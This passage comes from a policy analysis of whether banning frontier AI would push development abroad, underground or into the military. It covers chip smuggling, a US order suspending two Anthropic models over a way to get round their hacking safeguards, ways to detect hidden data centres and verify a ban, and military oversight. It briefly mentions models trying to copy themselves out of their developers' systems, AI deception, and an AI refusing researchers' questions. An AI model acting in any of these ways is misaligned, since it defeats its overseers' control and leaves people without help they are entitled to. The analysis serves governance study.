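This is a clear case of displacement, since the same developers do the work in a different place. But a rented chip in Malaysia is easier to monitor than a smuggled one in China, because the data centre has a known owner and keeps records of its customers. The United States can also threaten to cut off the data centre's supply of new hardware. If this work moved because of the controls, its danger ratio *k* may be lower than for work on smuggled chips.

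The United States began to close this route on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. The rule counts linked data centres together, so splitting the work between several sites doesn't avoid the limit.

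The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that choose which videos to show people. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for certain American companies. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that officials considered these countries unusually likely to let chips through to prohibited buyers. In December it was still far too early to know whether Chinese developers would give up the work, move it to a sixth country or hide who was renting the chips.

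Washington had meanwhile made some direct sales easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review of licence applications. Among the conditions in the Federal Register notice, shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers receive, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. The new policy replaces part of a ban with something like a licensing system, and companies that can buy chips legally have less reason to smuggle them. It also gives Chinese developers computing power that the old policy was meant to deny them.

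#### Slowing and displacement compared

Estimating the displaced share, *d*, requires comparing the number of chips that got through with the number China would have had without the controls, which nobody can observe. In 2023 Nvidia reported that China and other places affected by the controls had recently accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. A reasonable guess is therefore that China would have had 20% of the world's AI compute without the controls, although sales to China might have grown faster or more slowly than sales elsewhere.

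Epoch's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million. With a 20% share, China would have had 4.4 million, so its shortfall before smuggling was about 3.2 million. The table shows how much of the shortfall smuggling filled under three assumptions about China's share.

| China's share of world AI compute without controls | If smugglers brought in 290,000 | If they brought in 660,000 | If they brought in 1.6 million |
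|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14% | 31% | 76% |
| 20% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| 30% | 5% | 12% | 30% |

In the middle case, China ended up with a little over two-fifths of the compute it would have owned without the controls, so they reduced its hardware by much more than smuggling restored. In the case most favourable to the smugglers, at the top right of the table, the controls reduced China's hardware by only about 15%. These figures exclude rented chips, which would raise the displaced share by an unknown amount.

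Domestic chips have not filled the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, calculated that even if Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, made twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate, they would provide only about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. On the same assumption, the share would fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Part of the reason is that limits on chip-making equipment have kept Huawei's manufacturer on an older production process. A restriction can evidently hold back substitution if it also covers the tools needed to make the substitute.

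It is less clear that the chip shortage slowed Chinese models by a similar amount. The benchmark gaps that Abiri reports narrowed while the controls were in force. Chinese developers may have narrowed them by following American ones, and some had smuggled or rented chips. Without the controls they might have caught up completely, or their lower spending might have held them back anyway. Later benchmark gaps would be just as hard to interpret because they would still reflect all these influences. The chip controls are good evidence that a government can make hardware scarce for a determined rival, but weaker evidence that the scarcity keeps the rival far behind.

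### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model without some of the safeguards and was available only to vetted cyber defenders and research partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

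The Commerce Department used its export control powers in what the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls their first known use against a particular frontier model. These powers can apply inside the United States because American law may treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export.

The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, in which a user asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws. The Tech Portal's *US Govt asks Anthropic to cut access for its latest Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company obeyed but disagreed that the problem justified withdrawing a commercial product.

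The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. A narrow rule can therefore stop much more activity than its text requires if obeying it exactly is difficult and the company fears the penalties. In the break-even formula, *c*, the fraction of activity that a restriction stops, would then be higher than the text of the law suggests.

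The immediate effect was mostly to replace one Anthropic model with another. According to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, new sessions went to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Existing Fable sessions ended with an error, and software that called Fable directly stopped working until someone switched it to another model. Customers therefore had an easy way to stay with Anthropic. Only usage records from Anthropic and its competitors could show how many left, and even those would be hard to interpret because the public had been able to use Fable for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. The suspension was also temporary, and Anthropic had told customers from the start that it hoped to restore access quickly.

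A foreign government could respond over a longer period by building up its own AI industry, which would make *g*, the growth in rivals' risk, positive. The British minister for AI said the suspension raised the question of technological sovereignty, and he pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips. The order was only a day or two old, so an investment of that size can't have been a response to it. If Britain and others spent more later, it would be hard to separate this order's effect from the many other reasons to want domestic AI.

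European regulators also waited months to test Mythos after the export control orders, so a measure meant to make the model safer kept out some of the people whose job was to examine it. This happened without any work moving to a secret laboratory. A government that bans AI work after a disaster but continues some of it under a national-security exemption could easily weaken oversight in the same way, because foreign inspectors would be among the first to lose access.

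### Data-centre pauses in New York and Texas

The state data-centre pauses of 2026 are the least useful of the four cases for judging the risk of displacement. A data-centre company often considers sites in several states at once. If it drops a site in New York and builds in Ohio, the pause may have caused the move, but so may cheaper land or an earlier grid connection. To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow projects that had reached the same stage in several states before the pause began, and check which their owners moved, delayed or cancelled.

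Even a project that clearly moved would still be run by the same company under the same federal law, so its danger ratio *k* should be close to 1. If the displaced share *d* were almost 100%, *dk* would also be close to 1 and total risk would hardly change. A delay of a few months might lower risk slightly, and a rushed replacement site might raise it.

A state pause is also a weak test of what Leahy and Alfour predicted for a national ban on data centres, because moving to another state is much easier than developing better algorithms or moving to the Gulf. If companies moved abroad after a state pause, that would be strong evidence that they are quick to leave the country, but a move to another state would be little evidence of how they would respond to a national ban.

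### How far the displaced shares carry over

People moved faster when moving was easier. Italians could find a VPN in an afternoon, and Anthropic switched many of its customers automatically. Smuggling a large number of chips took front companies, false labels and years of planning. Of the four cases, the chip controls are the best guide to how much work could continue after a ban, because hardware is the hardest part of a frontier project to move.

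If the 21% in the middle of the table applied to a ban on development, the displaced work would have to become almost five times as dangerous as before for the ban to raise total risk. It would have to become twice as dangerous at 50% and about eleven times as dangerous at 9%. But these percentages measure computing power that reached China, not AI work that left the United States, and there are good reasons to expect a different figure for a ban.

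A ban on frontier AI would leave American companies with a huge amount of idle hardware, which they would want to sell or rent to foreign customers. Export controls would still apply to China, but many other countries could buy the chips much more easily. Epoch's central estimate is that all the chips smuggled into China through 2025 amount to just 3% of the world's AI compute. If even a small part of the idle hardware went abroad legally, it could exceed that amount. A ban would therefore need rules about existing chips as well as new ones.

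Chip smugglers also have a safe market in China, where selling the restricted chips isn't illegal. An American team that moved to a country without a ban could likewise operate legally there. If that country had signed a matching ban, the team would have to hide its hardware, staff and electricity use, so a smaller share of development would probably move abroad. The chip cases offer little evidence about whether a project could hide well enough, because that depends on how outsiders detect data centres.

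A mass-casualty disaster would also change people's motives, and none of these restrictions followed one. Chinese developers had no reason to think their own work had become unacceptable, and Italian programmers had lost a useful tool over a privacy dispute. After thousands of deaths, some engineers would refuse to continue, banks might stop lending, and other governments might seize hardware they would previously have ignored. But a government that saw what the system could do might also want its own, and could pay far more than a smuggler's customers. The existing cases don't show which reaction would be stronger.

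The biggest gap in this evidence is that none of the four cases involved a ban on development. OpenAI changed its privacy practices in Italy, Nvidia designed weaker chips, and Anthropic went further than its order required. Each company had a profitable business to protect by obeying, which a company closed by a sweeping ban would not have. The order to Anthropic came closest to restricting development, because it cut off the company's foreign employees from its best models. Researchers could start testing the fear of a brain drain by finding out whether any of those employees left and where they went.

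## Whether frontier AI work could continue in secret or in the military

Anyone who kept building frontier AI after a ban would need chips, electricity, buildings and skilled staff. A secret project would have to hide all of these from outsiders. A military project with a legal exemption could obtain them openly, so the worry there is who would check its work.

### What outsiders can see

The largest AI data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the hardware at Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November. Colossus 2, Elon Musk's site in Memphis, could draw 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

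Epoch finds these sites through company announcements, news reports, building permits and satellite images. It can often estimate a site's power from the visible cooling equipment, and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But most owners don't try to hide their sites, so this is better evidence that outsiders can measure a known data centre than that they can find a secret one. Epoch's coverage is also much weaker for sites below 100 MW.

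Outsiders can observe large data centres while they are being built. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and satellites can photograph them many times in that period. Epoch can also study sites in less open countries. In November it published a report on a Huawei data centre at Horinger in northern China.

Electricity use can also help reveal secret AI work. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the demand of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 MW, which no power company could overlook. Even a 10 MW site would show up in a utility's records. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar steady demand, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*. A government can also order only the utilities in its own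 country to hand over their records.

New chips are the easiest of the four to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today.

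Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Estimates for a whole country are rougher still. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used demand to estimate that China has the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, almost the same as another analyst's count of supply. The article acknowledges a good deal of guesswork and says that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

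Staff could also expose a hidden project by talking to journalists, defecting or attracting attention when they leave well-known jobs. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible and think governments could have them in place within a year. But relying on them is risky. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet the West had no senior defector from it until 1989. A hidden AI project would need far fewer people, and fewer still if AI systems did much of the research.

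These clues are much more useful to a government looking for illegal work on its own territory than to one looking abroad, where another government might protect a secret project. American officials could inspect buildings, subpoena chip sellers and question former employees, so a secret company laboratory inside the country that passed the ban is the least likely form of displacement.

### How large a hidden project could be

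Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. Below that size, a data centre looks increasingly like an ordinary commercial building. This threshold comes from one open study, in which a computer program examined satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

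That estimate assumes the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out a secret state facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end to be difficult to hide.

A site with 100,000 chips would have been the largest in the world in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then. At that pace, the largest site in November 2026 would have about 13 times as much capacity. Even a very successful secret project would therefore have the hardware that a leading company had two years earlier.

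The million untraced chips, about 5% of the world total, provide a rough check on the displaced share, *d*. If a worldwide ban stopped all other frontier work and all of those chips went to secret projects, those projects would have to be about 20 times as dangerous per unit of compute for the ban to raise risk. A difference that large seems unlikely. But if the first sufficiently powerful system would determine the outcome, the size of the largest hidden cluster matters more than the displaced share.

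Far less has been published on how soon outsiders would notice a secret project than on how large one could be. Past detection times vary widely. The United States suspected the true cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak within a year, but by then the Soviet programme had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for years. Outsiders might notice a new data centre during construction, but a group that already had its chips when the ban began would skip this most visible stage.

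Inspectors would need to find a secret cluster quickly because a training run can be short. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak speed would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month, around half of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Inspectors who found the cluster after a year could stop its owners from training another model, but the owners might already have copied the first one.

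### Proposals for checking a ban

In April 2023, a month after Elon Musk and other technology figures called for a pause on AI development, Jason Matheny told a Senate subcommittee that a pause other countries could verify would be "close to impossible". Matheny ran RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government. Fox News reported that he preferred licensing new models and restricting exports of AI technology.

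Researchers have since worked out in some detail what verification would involve. RAND itself published a study in 2024 of security features that manufacturers could build into chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of checks that use the chips' own security features, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. If one layer failed, another might still catch a violation. A project that spread its chips over many small sites would be hard to see from above, but it would need many accomplices, any of whom might talk. Much of the monitoring technology still needs to be built and tested against people trying to defeat it.

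The strictest detailed plan is a draft international agreement published in 2025 by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated total, and monitor runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. If inspectors couldn't confirm that the chips were doing permitted work, operators would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed off.

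Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the draft's training limit, so a smaller cluster is little threat by itself. But satellites can reliably detect only clusters about 600 times larger than that, so enforcing the limit would depend on tracking chips and on people reporting violations. Two other proposals, including one by Aguirre, set the ban at 10²⁷ operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach that limit, which makes a violation easier to catch. However, companies could legally train models far more capable than the ones a frightened public had just voted to stop.

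Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals and divided verification into three jobs. Inspectors must stop chips in monitored facilities from doing banned work, make sure new chips go to those facilities, and find existing chips that their owners haven't declared. They think governments could do the first two with current technology, if necessary by cutting the power or halting chip production. Finding undeclared chips is the weakest point, and fewer proposals deal with it in depth.

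Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether China would admit American inspectors, whether American companies would accept Chinese ones, or what anyone would do about a violation. Matheny was talking about an agreement that countries would actually make, so these proposals answer only part of his objection. They do show that "close to impossible" overstated the engineering difficulty.

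In MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher take up some of the missing questions. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop frontier AI development on demand. Governments could then use it to begin a worldwide halt, which might last decades. The agenda lists about 400 open questions, including which computers inspectors would need to monitor after a halt began and how governments should respond to an AI emergency.

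Building the Off Switch before a disaster would matter a great deal afterwards, because a legislature can ban frontier AI in a few weeks but can't compile a register of the world's chips that quickly. When a sudden ban took effect, regulators would know the least about where the chips were, and the chips' owners would have the strongest reason not to declare them.

### How falling compute needs shorten a ban's life

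Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. Suppose a system trained on 100,000 H100s causes the disaster. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could train an equally capable system in the same time with about 3,700 H100s three years later. At a factor of six each year, it would take about 460.

| Years after the ban | H100s needed if compute needs fall 3 times a year | H100s needed if they fall 6 times a year |
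|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 460 |

At the slower rate, the number of chips needed to repeat the disaster would fall below 10,000, the threshold for reliable satellite detection, after about two years and one month. At the faster rate, this would take only about 15 months. Starting with a million chips, ten times as many, would only about double these periods, to a little over four years and about two and a half years.

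The ban wouldn't fail on that date, because inspectors could still track chips and listen to whistleblowers. But each improvement would allow more groups to break it, and lawmakers would have to keep lowering the legal limit to cover the same danger. A rule that began with a handful of companies could end up covering universities and ordinary businesses, and more people would then want to repeal it.

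Better chips make the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart report that chips' performance per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three years the same amount of computing would need about a quarter of the electricity. A ban that allowed chip development to continue would make hidden sites smaller even if nobody improved the algorithms.

A worldwide ban would probably lower these rates. Thousands of researchers now publish their methods and test them on large clusters, while a secret team would have to find most improvements alone. If compute needs fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, a project that first needed 100,000 chips would take nearly six years to need only 10,000. This is a strong reason for a ban to cover research into more efficient training as well as large training runs, as MIRI's draft does. But research is even easier to hide than a small data centre,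 and a ban in one country wouldn't slow publication elsewhere.

Barnett and Scher think outsiders can probably see a lot of AI development as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. A well-verified ban may therefore be most useful for gaining a few years. Making it permanent would require governments to control the spread of ideas as well as hardware, which again raises Bostrom's fear that such a regime could become oppressive.

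### Which laws exempt military work

A defence ministry that took over frontier development might not need to hide its data centres, because the EU AI Act exempts military AI. A company that also sold its system to civilian customers would still have to comply for those sales, so the exemption is most valuable to a developer that stops serving the public. A sweeping civilian ban would push companies towards working only for the military.

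The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, also excludes national defence and doesn't require governments to apply it to national security. China's rules for public AI products wouldn't cover a military project either. In the United States, California and New York can regulate private developers, but states generally can't regulate a federal agency's own work. The Sanders and Casar bill is federal, but it's unclear whether it would apply to the Pentagon.

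International law applies to how armies use weapons, but hardly to how they train AI models. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) finds no binding standards for the design, validation or deployment of military AI. The paper focuses on weapons that use AI to choose targets, some of which are already in service. A weapon that works well in the forests where engineers tested it may misidentify vehicles in a desert. The researchers also warn that classified funding can draw civilian scientists into military work and stop them from publishing it.

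### Who checks American military AI in 2026

Until 2026, a company's terms of use were one of the few outside limits on how the Pentagon used frontier models. Anthropic reportedly refused to drop safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March, the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products from the defence supply chain under two laws. The Pentagon then signed contracts with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several other companies, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*.

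Anthropic sued over both designations. In August a federal judge in California called one "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Anthropic's Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and the company had objected to a possible military operation. The court accepted the Pentagon's fear that a model might refuse to cooperate in combat and cost lives. It didn't require evidence that Anthropic meant harm, though the dissenting judge would have.

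The ruling may let the government use this power against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. A company that wants defence contracts therefore has a strong reason not to impose such restrictions. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to Anthropic's request, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

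The case is about the military's use of privately trained models rather than displaced development, but it suggests that displacement would remove one route to public and judicial scrutiny. The public learned of the dispute, and judges reviewed it, because an independent company was able to say no. If the Pentagon trained its own models after a civilian ban, there would be no supplier to object.

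#### The Senate bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June. It would require a very senior Pentagon official to approve in writing each "high-consequence" use of AI, including support for lethal targeting and offensive cyber operations. Approval would depend on realistic tests, a legal review and clear procedures for shutting the system down. Congress's armed services committees would normally receive 15 days' notice before the first deployment, or notice within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The bill would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets or launching nuclear weapons, and would restrict autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

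The bill leaves much of a displaced frontier project uncovered, because its approval rule applies only to "operational deployment", which excludes training and experiments in a controlled environment. A military laboratory could build a model more powerful than any civilian company's without needing approval under the rule. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, before any deployment.

The bill's incident rules would cover more of this work. Contractors that supply frontier models would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model, or a model's attempt to copy itself out of their systems. They would have seven days to report other worrying behaviour, such as deception or automated research towards more powerful AI. The Pentagon would then have a week to tell the armed services committees, and would have to do the same for incidents it discovered itself. Legislators would therefore learn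 more than they do now, but the public might not, because the reports could remain classified.

Gillibrand and two other Democratic senators reportedly planned to attach their similar bills to the annual defence authorisation act. A Senate panel had approved some rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that the House and Senate were still negotiating the final act.

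The Pentagon may get the hardware for a large project of its own. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Pentagon's request for the 2027 fiscal year includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. By common industry estimates, that is about the price of one of today's largest AI data centres. Congress hadn't passed the separate spending package that would pay for it, and leading legislators disliked the plan. But after a civilian ban, the Pentagon could also take over chips that companies were no longer allowed to use.

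### Could armed forces run frontier AI carefully?

Bostrom worries that a military project would be more secret, more interested in destruction and perhaps less competent at alignment. The best counterexample is the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. The law exempts its reactors from civilian licensing, and much about them is classified. Yet the Navy reports no reactor accident since the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in 1955, a total of more than 7,000 years of reactor operation.

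Their safety owes a lot to how the Navy organised the programme. A single office, Naval Reactors, controls the design, operation, maintenance and disposal of every reactor, and trains the crews. It answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it for more than three decades and personally interviewed officers who wanted to join. Later directors have served eight-year terms, usually long enough to deal with the results of their own decisions.

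Other armed forces did much worse with the same technology. In January 1961 an experimental US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. The Soviet navy, which was trying to catch up with the Americans, had a series of serious reactor accidents. One aboard the submarine *K-19* in 1961 killed eight men within weeks, and another during refuelling in 1985 killed ten. A military programme can be very careful, but military control doesn't guarantee it. If a frightened government hurriedly set up an AI project to stay ahead of a rival, the project might resemble the Soviet navy's reactor programme more than Rickover's.

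AI would also be harder to run this way. The Navy wants a reactor to produce steady power, and its own sailors live a few metres away, so safety and military usefulness mostly go together. A cyber weapon, by contrast, can work as intended and still cause a disaster. Naval engineers also understand why reactors fail and can use a proven design for decades. Nobody yet has an equally reliable way to align a very capable AI system, and developers replace their models every few months.

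A government-run project would have some safety advantages. Barnett and Scher compare a national project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI, with today's lightly regulated companies. They rate the risk of misuse as low for a national project and high for the companies, because a government could apply safeguards centrally and keep models away from criminals and terrorists. But they rate the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high for a national project and medium for the companies, and the risk of losing control of the AI as high for both. These ratings are judgements by two people who want a worldwide halt, but the ratings don't support the idea that military work is worse in every respect.

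The military could take over so much work that even a modest danger ratio *k* could make a ban backfire. An organisation like Naval Reactors might keep *k* low enough, but legislators would need to create it before they handed over the work. Naval Reactors itself, under Rickover, had years to develop its methods on a few small reactors.

A national-security exemption would also make secret projects in other countries harder to stop. Foreign governments couldn't tell from satellite images what an exempt American data centre was doing, and they would have little reason to open their own military sites to inspectors while that one stayed closed. The United States could therefore lose the inspections it would need to find a secret Chinese programme.
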